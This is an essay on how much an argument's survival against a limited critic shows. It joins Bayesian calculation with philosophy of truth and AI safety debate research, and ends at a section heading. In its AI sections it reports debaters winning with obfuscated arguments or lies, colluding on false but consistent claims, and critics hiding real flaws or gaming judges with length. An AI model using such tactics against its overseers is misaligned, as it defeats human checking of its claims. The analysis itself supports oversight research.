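# What an argument's survival of rebuttal by a limited critic shows

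## What it means for an argument to survive a limited critic

An argument survives a critic when the critic has finished looking for a rebuttal and none has succeeded. Many claims gain credibility this way, as when referees find no error in a paper or opposing counsel fails to discredit a witness's account. How much credibility they deserve is an old philosophical question, because every actual critic has limited knowledge and time and may have missed a flaw. The question now has practical importance in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because some proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on one system to criticise another's arguments.

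Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and exactly one of them is false. A critic has time to check five steps, picks them at random, and recognises a false step whenever it checks one. The critic has a 5/20 chance of finding the false step, so the flawed argument survives 75% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the critic would have to check 19 of the 20 steps.

Saying that the argument "survived" could mean three things. It could mean that no successful rebuttal exists, which is false in the example because anyone who happens to open the bad step can refute the argument. It could mean that this critic found no rebuttal, which is true in three runs out of four. Or it could mean that whatever the critic found did not persuade the decision-maker. An observer can see the second and third directly but has to infer the first, which is usually what people wanted to know.

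The arguer is the person or system that puts forward an argument and defends it, the critic searches for a rebuttal, and the judge decides whether a rebuttal succeeds. Sometimes one person is both critic and judge, as when a mathematician reads a proof alone. An argument can survive because the critic finds no rebuttal. When the critic and judge are separate, it can also survive because the critic identifies a real flaw but fails to persuade the judge.

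In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong language model, debated pairs of statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One copy defended the true statement and the other defended the false one. Non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement, but more than four in ten judgments still favored the false statement after a capable opponent had argued against it. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though a fall of that size could be chance.

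### The limits of critics

A bounded critic has limited knowledge, time, computation or number of attempts. In the 20-step case the limit is time. A critic with limited knowledge can read every step and still pass the false one, because it lacks the fact that would expose the error. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. An internal model attempted ten research-level mathematics questions for which correctness "is hard to establish without expert review", and the process included exchanges with ChatGPT to verify the proofs. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, one submission that the company had been confident in was incorrect.

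A critic may also know everything relevant and still lack the computation to work through it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a claim about the exact number of primes below 2<sup>n</sup>. Testing a single number for primality is quick, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> numbers to test, and the best counting method the paper cites still takes roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. For large n, a critic working alone has no practical way to tell the right total from one that is off by one, even if the critic understands primes perfectly. An arguer can exploit this limit with an obfuscated argument, which is a flawed argument built so that finding the flaw takes far more computation than producing the argument did.

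Rules can limit a critic's attempts even when it has time to spare. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic must name the first mistake. If the arguer can defend the lemma the critic names, the critic cannot move on to another. There are good reasons for such rules, but they also have drawbacks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, capped critiques at 150 words or fewer because critics without a cap had learned to win on almost every question by writing at length, which the AI judge favoured. They acknowledge that the cap also stops a critic from making a subtle point properly.

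Survival also shows less when the critic gains nothing by finding a flaw, since it may stop looking early or not report what it finds. Irving and colleagues made their two systems strict opponents partly because systems that were both rewarded for appearing honest could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. However, a critic with every incentive to attack will object to sound arguments too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) allows the critic to agree with the proposed answer, so its agreement provides some information. If the critic must always object, an argument can survive only when the judge decides in its favor.

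### Detection and false alarms

Two probabilities summarise how these limits affect a critic. Its detection rate is the probability that it defeats a flawed argument, and its miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it defeats an argument that has no flaw. The critic in the example has a detection rate of 25% and a miss rate of 75%. Its false-alarm rate is zero because it makes no mistakes about the steps it reads.

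Small imperfections change both figures. If the critic recognises the false step only four times in five when it checks that step, the detection rate drops to 20%. If it also wrongly condemns 2% of the sound steps it checks, it will reject a flawless argument almost 10% of the time. Neither rate means much alone. If a critic objects to every argument and the judge upholds every objection, the detection rate is 100%, but no sound argument survives either. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critics were approaching this.

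The detection rate is hard to state for a real critic, unlike in the 20-step case, where everything is stipulated. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what is needed to justify such a rate. In its main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements the schedule must meet, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records, rejecting the claim if any check fails. If the schedule contains a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model answers.

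Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only because a false claim had a known chance of failing it. Asking the model to explain an entry may help the organiser decide where to look next, but they don't count the explanation as evidence. They also account for human error. If q is an upper bound on the probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and c is a lower bound on the probability that the person executes it correctly, then a false claim passes the check as carried out with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). With 20 requirements and a person who executes the check correctly at least 80% of the time, this bound is 96%, compared with 95% without human error, so each check is guaranteed only a 4% chance of catching a false claim.

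They use such figures to derive a guarantee, which is an upper bound on the probability of false acceptance (accepting a false claim because it passed every check). But each extra check also gives a true claim one more chance to fail because someone makes a mistake.

All of this depends on having the complete list of requirements before the review starts. Schedules come with such a list, but most arguments do not, so nobody can say what fraction of the possible objections the critic has covered. The detection rate also depends on both the critic and the kind of argument, so a rate measured on one kind may not apply to another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work in which larger language models produced answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics.

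### A flawed argument and a false conclusion

In the schedule example, a failed requirement makes the claim false. In general, though, a false premise or bad step in an argument only removes the argument's support for its conclusion, which may still be true. Defeating the argument returns the question to where it stood before anyone made the argument.

A recent case in mathematics shows the difference between refuting an argument and refuting its conclusion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument of one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. It left the three manuscripts without valid proofs, but was not by itself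 a reason to think their theorems false. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 further proofs that needed repairs, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics. When an author can repair a proof, the original argument was flawed, but a better one supports the same conclusion.

Some of these manuscripts had also passed a much stricter critic than any human referee. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. The checker catches bad steps at a rate as close to 100% as any critic's, so a proof that survives it has sound steps. But at the time of their review nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so a flawless proof could still establish something slightly different from what people wanted to know.

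Outside mathematics, an argument can also fail because of something it never mentions. A defeater is a consideration that, if known, would remove the support an argument gives its conclusion. Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Everything Bob first said for Bali could be true, and a critic sampling his steps at random would never come across the passport problem. The verdict also depends on where the exchange stops, since the case for Bali seems to fail after Alice's second remark but recovers after Bob's reply.

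### Why the question arises for AI

AI systems already give people arguments that those people could not have produced and may not be able to check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that a method of oversight must remain reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. An obvious choice of critic is another AI system of similar ability, so that the human only has to judge the dispute between the two systems.

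Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this arrangement in 2018 and called it debate. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing against themselves, as programs have learned Go. The proposal depends on a claim they call empirical, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that when both sides play optimally, each does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. The full case for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints far too large to show anyone. But if two strong opponents each choose their best replies, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two professionals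 is stronger by watching them play one game.

If the critic played optimally, the different senses of "survived" would be equivalent. An optimal critic finds a rebuttal that would win over the judge whenever one exists, so if it fails, no such rebuttal exists. Whether the judge responds to the right things is a separate question. Irving and colleagues wrote that optimal play "is unachievable for any practical system", that what matters is play close to it, and that their hope for such play was "far from a solid argument". They also warned that an arguer much stronger than its critic may be able to lie in ways the critic cannot refute.

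"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which a rebuttal existed but never reached the judge. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge that could not see the rest. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% on random pixels. The lies that won on the other 11% or so of images clustered on a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy, probably because the rules let the programs reveal only pixels with ink on them. The honest program therefore couldn't refute the lie by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

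Later results have been mixed. Carro and colleagues, reviewing the field, note that debate helps judges most clearly when the debaters can see a text the judge cannot, and that without this advantage it does not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues found that training a model through debate made it less prone to exploit its judge's errors. All of these experiments use critics well short of optimal, as do all referee reports and cross-examinations. A tester can sometimes estimate such a critic's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many the critic catches, but sometimes there is little to go on. Either way, an argument's survival can't count for much until someone has judged how likely this critic was to defeat it if it were flawed.

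## Philosophical accounts that link truth to surviving criticism

Several philosophers have given surviving criticism a larger role than any actual critic's detection rate would justify. John Stuart Mill thought it the best ground anyone has for trusting a belief. Charles Sanders Peirce and Crispin Wright described kinds of truth that consist in surviving all possible inquiry. Their accounts can do this because they assume idealised critics with unlimited time. Others, including Karl Popper and John Pollock, tried to explain what survival amounts to when criticism stops partway, as it always does in practice.

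### Mill, Peirce and Wright

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for free discussion partly on the ground that people are fallible. Even our best-supported beliefs, he wrote, have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody tries, or those who try fail, "we are far enough from certainty still", but we may rely on having come as close to the truth as is possible in our own day. Mill also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, because a teacher who presents an opponent's case only to answer it is unlikely to do it justice.

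Mill's example was Newton's physics. He said that if nobody were allowed to question it, people could not be as sure of it as they were. Physicists did question it, and within sixty years Einstein had replaced it. Mill's wording allows for this, since the closest approach to the truth possible in 1859 may not have been very close. But he offers no way to tell how close a given view is to the truth, which is what someone holding an unrefuted argument needs to know.

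Peirce set no time limit on inquiry when he defined truth as the "opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed by all who investigate" (quoted in Wright 2000, *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*). He seems to have believed that inquiry would actually reach this agreement. The view that philosophers now call Peircean holds that a statement is true if and only if anyone who investigated it under ideal conditions, at the limit of all possible inquiry, would believe it. This view doesn't require that inquiry ever reach that limit.

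This definition causes a problem when applied to a statement about the ideal conditions themselves. Wright generalises an argument by Alvin Plantinga. Let Q be the statement that conditions are ideal. By the definition, Q is true exactly when investigators would believe Q if conditions were ideal. Suppose conditions could be ideal without investigators believing Q. Q would then be true, but the definition would make it false, because investigators in ideal conditions do not believe it. The definition therefore rules this situation out, so investigators in ideal conditions always believe Q. But that is all the definition requires for Q to be true, so it implies that conditions are ideal now, which nobody thinks.

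One response to Plantinga's argument is to keep only half of the definition: if a statement is true, ideal investigators would believe it. The argument then fails because its last step needs the other half, that whatever ideal investigators would believe is true. But inferring truth from survival also requires that other half. Wright notes that without it even an ideal theory could be false.

Hilary Putnam said that no single situation is ideal for judging every statement, but that there are good situations for judging particular ones. For "there is a chair in my study", a very good one is to be in the study with the lights on and a clear head, and to look. Plantinga's argument then applies only if the conditions for judging some statement are also good conditions for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright asks whether anyone can be certain that this never happens. Putnam's version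 also suits limited critics better. Almost anyone can get into a good position to check for a chair, so a claim that survives an honest look is very probably true. It is much less clear what an equally good position would be for judging a theory of justice, or how a critic would know it had reached one.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright proposes that a statement is superassertible if some available state of information warrants it and every extension of that state, through further scrutiny or new information, warrants it too. This definition doesn't refer to a final state of inquiry. A critic who fails to find a rebuttal has checked a few of the possible extensions. Even a thousand such failures don't establish superassertibility, because the next piece of information might remove the warrant. A successful rebuttal doesn't rule it out either, since later information might restore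 the warrant permanently.

Wright allows "true" many uses and equates truth with superassertibility in only some of them, as Seymour (1995) explains in *The Truth about Deflationism*. Wright (1994) discusses fiction as an exception in *Realism Pure and Simple*. A statement about the people of Middlemarch is warranted, broadly, if it agrees with George Eliot's novel. A critic who goes by the novel will never refute "Dorothea married Mr Casaubon", whatever new information turns up, although no such people existed. So however long the criticism goes on, survival leads to truth only if the critics' standards are related to truth.

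Others doubt that the link holds even where Wright wants it. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many of our tests are not "sure fire", even under ideal conditions. To serve as a kind of truth, superassertibility must also satisfy the equivalence schema, which requires, for example, that "snow is white" be superassertible if and only if snow is white. Smith, in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, argues that Wright's attempted proof that it does so relies on a premise Wright has not properly motivated.

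### Winning against every opponent

Logicians can sometimes show that no critic will ever succeed. Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed dialogical logic from the late 1950s as a game in which a proponent asserts a formula and an opponent attacks it under fixed rules. An opponent who attacks "A and B" picks one of the two parts, and the proponent must assert it. An opponent who attacks "if A then B" must grant A, and the proponent must then assert B. The proponent may assert a simple statement, one with no logical parts, only if the opponent has already asserted it. A player with no move left loses.

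For example, suppose the proponent asserts "if A and B, then A". The opponent attacks by granting "A and B". The proponent asks for the first part, the opponent has to assert A, and the proponent repeats it. The opponent has no moves left and had no alternative at any earlier step. The proponent therefore has a winning strategy, which is a way to win whatever the opponent does. The formulas for which the proponent has a winning strategy are exactly the logically valid ones.

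The formula "if A, then A and B" is invalid, but the proponent can still win a game over it. The opponent grants A, the proponent asserts "A and B", and the opponent may ask for one of the two parts. If the opponent asks for B, the proponent loses, because the opponent never granted B. If the opponent asks for A, the proponent repeats it and wins. An opponent who chooses at random therefore misses the error half the time, even in a formula this short. Winning one game is weak evidence that a formula is valid, but a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does proves it.

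Whether a formula survives attack also depends on the rules. When the opponent attacks "A or not A", the proponent chooses which part to defend. Suppose the proponent chooses "not A" and the opponent replies by asserting A. If the rules let the proponent go back and choose A instead, the proponent wins, and the game gives classical logic. If they don't, the proponent loses, and the game gives intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law.

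A critic can check every possible counterexample if the problem is small enough. Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, point out that an exhaustive search that finds no counterexample gives conclusive justification, as in logician Evert Beth's method of semantic tableaux. A formula with 30 simple statements has about a billion combinations of true and false, which a computer can check. They add that such a search isn't possible for open-ended argument in ordinary language.

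Winning this game against every possible opponent would still prove less than most people want from an argument, because the game tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and the rules don't let the opponent appeal to observation. For example, "If all swans are white and this bird is a swan, then this bird is white" survives every possible opponent, and the existence of black swans doesn't refute it.

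### When criticism stops early

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper argued that scientists can never verify a general theory, only try to refute it. A theory is corroborated to the extent that it has survived severe tests. A test is severe if the result the theory predicts would be unlikely given only what people already believed without the theory. Popper later described corroboration as an "evaluating report of past performance" and denied that it implied anything about how the theory would do in future.

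Wesley Salmon objected that people use theories to make predictions. An engineer who wants a bridge to stay up needs a reason to rely on the well-tested theory over one that has passed no tests, and a theory's record in past tests provides that reason only if past success bears on the future. Popper's best reply is that choosing the best-tested theory is still the most rational thing to do, because there is nothing better to choose, even though success isn't assured. This may be enough for someone who has to act today, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a theory is reliable enough to act on at all. In her later work on severe testing, Deborah Mayo tries to address that question with probabilities.

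Pollock studied what he called defeasible reasoning, which is good but falls short of proof. His main example, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, is a person who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the person regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls Herbert's remark a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it gives the person a reason not to rely on Herbert but no reason to think that all swans are white.

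Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, describe Pollock's first procedure for deciding which arguments win. All arguments stand at the start. In each later round, an argument stands if and only if no argument that stood in the previous round defeats it. An argument is ultimately undefeated if there is some round after which it always stands. In the swan case, Herbert's argument defeats the generalisation in the first round, and Simon's defeats Herbert's. The generalisation returns in the second round because Herbert's argument no longer stands, and nothing changes after that. Pollock later revised the procedure to deal with arguments that defeat themselves, but the result in the swan case stayed the same.

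A critic who stops after one round therefore reaches a different verdict from one who continues. Pollock calls a conclusion "justified" for someone if it is undefeated relative to all the reasoning that person has done so far, and "warranted" if it would be undefeated relative to all the reasoning the person could do from the same starting information. If the birdwatcher has heard both men but has thought through only what Herbert said, more thought will restore the generalisation without any new facts.

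A European who has never seen a black swan may be warranted in believing that all swans are white, even though Australia has black swans. Warrant in this sense requires a belief to survive further reasoning from the same information, so a warranted belief can be false when the information is poor, even if the reasoning is perfect. Superassertibility also requires the warrant to survive new information. The European's belief isn't superassertible, because a trip to Australia would remove its warrant.

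No reasoner can avoid this gap by being careful. A conclusion P is warranted only if its negation is not a theorem of logic, since a proof of "not P" would defeat it. A computer can list every theorem of the predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some", but a result of Alonzo Church implies that no procedure can list everything that is not a theorem. A reasoner that waits until it confirms that nothing defeats P may therefore wait forever. If it doesn't wait, it will sometimes accept conclusions that it would have to give up after more thought. Pollock built a program, OSCAR, that draws conclusions from its reasoning so far, acts on them when it has to, and withdraws them if it later finds a defeater.

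Chesñevar and Simari (1996) argue in *Some theoretical considerations on resource-bounded defeasible argumentation* that disputes usually have bounded resources, so the notion of an ultimately supported claim cannot be separated from those bounds. The bounds matter because the number of possible exchanges grows quickly. As they explain in *A formalization of defeasible argumentation using labelled deductive systems*, deciding whether someone should believe a conclusion requires considering the defeaters of its argument, the defeaters of those defeaters, and so on. If every argument has ten possible defeaters, there are a million different exchanges after six replies.

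*The computational value of debate in defeasible reasoning* (1995) argues that debate is the most efficient way to argue with limited resources. In *Process and Policy*, Loui recommends formal dialogue for reasoners with bounded resources who must search one line at a time. Even if both are right, a critic who makes the best use of an hour may still miss a flaw that takes a week to find.

### Bounded defensibility

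If every verdict depends on how much effort went into it, one option is to report the effort. Chesñevar and Simari suggested that the resources spent could measure a claim's "justification degree". Bricman and colleagues turn this into a formula. They define a debater's power as the computation it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses it. The defensibility of a position is then the smallest ratio of challenger's to defender's power at which some rival position wins:

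δ(A) = min { d | π(A, p) < π(B, d·p) }

Here π(A, p) is a debater who holds position A with power p, and "<" means that the debater on the left reliably loses to the one on the right. The minimum runs over all positive values of d and p and all rival positions B. The challenger needs at least ten times the defender's power to win if δ(A) = 10, but only a tenth of it if δ(A) = 0.1. A position that nobody could defeat, however much power they had, would have infinite defensibility.

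This is better than reporting only that an argument survived, because it gives some information about what the argument survived. It also allows positions to be compared by how hard they are to defeat. Bricman and colleagues remark that defeating the case for slavery took sustained effort, but that the position that replaced it looks even harder to defeat.

Bricman and colleagues propose running many debates with DebateGPT, a language model they trained to simulate the parties, and scoring them with ArgRank, an algorithm that rates the parties using the network of support and attack among their statements. One debater beats another if a statistical test finds a significant difference between their ratings. A position's defensibility score therefore depends on how well DebateGPT argues and on what ArgRank rewards. A scorer that favored long speeches, as the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues'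 experiments did, would give high defensibility to whatever is easiest to defend at length. With too few debates, the test may also miss a small but real advantage for the challenger. Bricman and colleagues acknowledge that DebateGPT's failure to undermine a position in a few debates would not show that the position is irrefutable.

A deeper problem with the ratio is that it can depend on how much power the defender has. Bricman and colleagues assume that only relative power matters, so that multiplying both sides' power by the same number changes nothing. But suppose a position rests on a bad step that takes 1,000 hours to find, and that no defence works once the challenger has found it. The challenger then needs 100 times the defender's power if the defender has 10 hours, equal power if the defender has 1,000, and a hundredth of the power if the defender has 100,000. The formula takes the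 minimum over all levels of power, so this position's true defensibility is arbitrarily close to zero, but an experimenter who could give the defender only 10 hours would report 100.

The minimum also covers every rival position, while an actual challenger can try only the ones it comes up with. Apart from sampling error, measured defensibility can therefore overstate the true value but not understate it.

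### Rebuttals nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists often accept a theory because it is the only one left after they have eliminated the rivals they could think of. This works only if the true theory was among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he examined nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. He argued that each of them failed to conceive of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well and that later biologists took up. Stanford calls these unconceived alternatives, and he infers that today's fundamental theories probably have some too. More time may not help a critic who has missed such an alternative, because the rebuttal needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

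The best reply is that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, with better instruments and strong rewards for overturning an accepted view, so the old rate of failure may not carry over. Stanford has answered that peer review and competition for grants may make researchers more cautious about radical alternatives. Neither side can easily measure how many ideas today's scientists are missing, although Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue in their no-alternatives argument that a long failure to find alternatives to a theory can give it some support.

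Stanford's objection loses its force when someone can list the possibilities beforehand, as with the conference schedule, but we have no such list for scientific theories about the distant past or the very small.

Nathan Ballantyne raised a similar worry about philosophy in *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014). Some gifted people who might easily have become philosophers died young, and many more never had the chance to study. If they had written, some would surely have raised objections to views that now look safe, including some that defenders of those views could not have answered. We don't know what these objections are, but Ballantyne thinks that knowing they probably exist should lower our confidence in those views.

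A defender can reply that those philosophers would also have produced new arguments for the views, and answers to each other's objections. This is a fair point, so missing counterarguments alone don't show which way the full debate would have gone. But anyone confident in a view needs some reason to expect that it would have come out ahead, and its survival against the critics who happened to exist is only a weak one. How weak depends on the subject. A few dozen more philosophers could transform the debate about free will, but if thousands of mathematicians have already checked a short proof, a few dozen more are unlikely to find a gap.

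### True claims that fail and truths out of reach

Criticism can also defeat the right answer. In Pollock's example, Herbert was correct that not all swans are white, perhaps by luck, and Simon's remark removed the birdwatcher's only reason to believe it. Philosophers call Simon's remark a misleading defeater, meaning a good reason to stop believing something true. Pollock (1994) gives a simpler case in *Justification and Defeat*, where two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining. Each argument defeats the other, and Pollock thinks a sensible person should believe neither, although one of the friends is right.

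Defenders of survival can reply that misleading defeaters have defeaters of their own. Someone may discover that Simon has a grudge against Herbert, or may look out of the window. For this reason, superassertibility allows a warrant to be lost along the way, provided it eventually holds up for good. This reply works as long as inquiry continues. But a bounded critic may stop before the misleading defeater is itself defeated, and so reject a true claim for what looked like an excellent reason.

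Some truths may be beyond the reach of any inquiry. Wright discusses Putnam's example, the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe". A jury in Massachusetts acquitted her in 1893, and it may now be impossible to establish what happened. Putnam says that the sentence may well be true anyway, and that it would be true simply because she did it. If she did and the decisive evidence is gone, her denial is a false claim that could survive every future critic.

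Wright replies that our opportunities to find things out are limited in space and time, so whether evidence of an event reaches us can be pure luck. One can accept this and still hold that no truth is entirely beyond possible justification. As with the chair in the study, the good position for judging this sentence was inside the Borden house on the morning of the murders. That may save the connection between truth and possible evidence, but only by appealing to a witness who was there, which doesn't help a critic who has only the surviving evidence.

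Putnam had also argued that checking some statements rules out checking others, so that no state of inquiry could settle both. Wright thinks this is a problem for a Peircean only if we assume that each statement is true or false whether or not anyone can know which. A Peircean can decline to assume this, but that means departing from classical logic, which many people will find unacceptable for a question as ordinary as who killed the Bordens.

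### Whether every bad argument has a defeater

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, makes an assumption that would rule out undetectable flaws. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* begins with Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by a person's own values, there is always some way to explain why to that person. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and extends the idea to arguments, assuming that every bad argument has a defeater and every bad defeater has a defeater in turn. The case for this assumption is that it is hard to see what could make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it. Demski says Armstrong's conjecture isn't clearly true or false.

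Demski's assumption concerns only whether a defeater exists, not whether a given critic can find it. It holds in the example of the 20-step argument, even though the critic there usually misses the false step. In the discussion below the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, lists as a separate premise that debaters can find a defeater if one exists. No bad argument survives if both premises hold, but any number might if only Demski's does.

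A critic who has found a defeater may also keep quiet about it. In Demski's version of debate, a player gains one point for apparently defeating the other's last statement and loses two if the other then appears to defeat that rebuttal. Suppose a critic sees a real flaw and has a 90% chance of convincing the judge of it, but the arguer has a 50% chance of then convincing the judge with a dishonest answer. Speaking up would gain the critic 0.9 points on average and lose 1, so the critic scores better by conceding. Shah pointed out that a dishonest first player could win this way, and Demski agreed this was a serious problem.

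Demski also had to assume that the players can detect some difference between honest and dishonest arguments. If a clever enough opponent can find a convincing reply to anything, true or false, whoever speaks last wins the debate. Demski suspects that every claim has a defeater that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find, but that misleading defeaters can be much harder to find than honest ones. If so, strengthening a weak critic helps it catch bad arguments, but a strong enough critic can defeat good arguments too, unless the judge improves along with it.

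## How much a failed search for flaws should raise confidence

If we know a critic's detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the prior probability that an argument is unflawed, we can calculate how much the argument's survival should raise our confidence in it.

Suppose a critic with a false-alarm rate of 10% examines 1,000 arguments, half of them flawed. It wrongly defeats 50 of the 500 unflawed arguments, so 450 survive. If its detection rate is 95%, 25 of the flawed arguments survive too, and 450 of the 475 survivors, or about 95%, are unflawed. If its detection rate is only 60%, 200 flawed arguments survive and the share falls to 450 in 650, or 69%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula, where u is the prior, a the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate:

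P(unflawed | survived) = u(1 − a) / [u(1 − a) + (1 − u)(1 − d)]

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the argument is unflawed divided by the probability that it is flawed. Survival multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − a)/(1 − d), which is 18 for the stronger critic and 2.25 for the weaker one.

If the detection rate is zero, all 500 flawed arguments survive alongside the 450 unflawed ones, and the probability that a surviving argument is unflawed drops to 47%. Survival counts slightly against an argument here, because this critic defeats unflawed arguments more often than flawed ones. A critic could behave this way if it shared the arguer's mistake and objected only to people who avoided it. Survival raises confidence only when the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, and changes nothing when the two are equal.

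*Odds Law* (2026) points out that a critic whose detection rate is below its false-alarm rate is still informative if we reverse its verdicts. In the example, all 50 arguments that the critic defeats are unflawed, so a defeat would prove that an argument is good. Detection rates can fall below false-alarm rates in practice. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an AI verifier accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones.

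The prior matters as much as the critic does. With the false-alarm rate still at 10%, the probability that a surviving argument is unflawed is:

| Prior | Detection rate 95% | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 67% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 95% | 69% | 47% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 89% |

An argument that looked unlikely to work remains doubtful even after a strong critic has failed to defeat it. If a critic can check only five of an argument's 20 steps, detects 25% of flawed arguments and raises no false alarms, surviving that critic raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 57%.

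### Arguments from ignorance

Inferring that an argument is unflawed because nobody has found a flaw is an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks have long listed as a fallacy. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't. But it can be quite reasonable to conclude that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, not their form. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this approach to other supposed fallacies, such as begging the question.

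*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) applies Bayes' rule to the drug example. The toxicity test corresponds to the critic, and the test's sensitivity to the critic's detection rate. If the prior is 50% and the test is better than chance, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever the false-alarm rate is lower than the miss rate. The critic with a 60% detection rate meets this condition. An argument it defeats is 86% likely to be flawed, while one that survives is only 69% likely to be unflawed. For the critic with a 95% detection rate, survival is the stronger evidence. An argument it defeats is 90% likely to be flawed, while one that survives is 95% likely to be unflawed.

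Using the formula requires knowing how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. For example, if a railway timetable lists every stop and doesn't mention Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there. Philosophers call such a source epistemically closed, and Hahn and colleagues argue that closure comes in degrees. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he'll miss it. If nobody has replied yet, his silence is no evidence that he will come. If half of those who aren't coming would have said so by now, a 50% prior that Smith will come rises to 67%. If nine in ten would have, it rises to 91%.

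Hahn and colleagues also asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate how convincing they found short arguments, from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Whether the listener already "sort of" believed the conclusion or was "fairly convinced" of it changed the average by only 0.15, but those two descriptions are close. People seem to consider the quality of a search, but this doesn't show that they give it the right weight.

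Some reasonable arguments from ignorance may not depend on the search at all. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that they don't all require the principle "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". An acquittal is a plausible example. A court may be right to treat Lizzie Borden as innocent because the prosecution failed to prove her guilt, even if a guilty person could easily have escaped conviction. That is a reason to treat her as innocent, but it leaves open how probable her innocence is.

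### From an unflawed argument to a true conclusion

The probability that an argument is unflawed is usually different from the probability that its conclusion is true. Let g be the probability that the conclusion is true if the argument is unflawed, and b the probability that it is true if the argument is flawed. If v is the probability that a surviving argument is unflawed, then:

P(conclusion true | survived) = vg + (1 − v)b

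For a valid proof from true premises, g is 1. For an argument that only makes its conclusion likely, g might be 0.9, and b might be 0.3 because there is some other reason to believe the conclusion. The conclusion then has a probability of 60% before the critic with a 60% detection rate examines the argument, and 72% if the argument survives. This is a gain of about 12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the argument itself.

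The gain is smaller still when people already have good reasons to believe the conclusion. If mathematicians think a theorem is 80% likely to be true even if a new proof of it fails, the proof's survival against this critic raises their confidence in the theorem from 90% to 94%. The proof may still be very valuable, but most of their confidence in the theorem came from elsewhere.

This calculation assumes that the critic attacks only the argument. If the critic also looks for counterexamples to the conclusion and finds none, that is some evidence for the conclusion even if the argument is bad.

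### More than one critic

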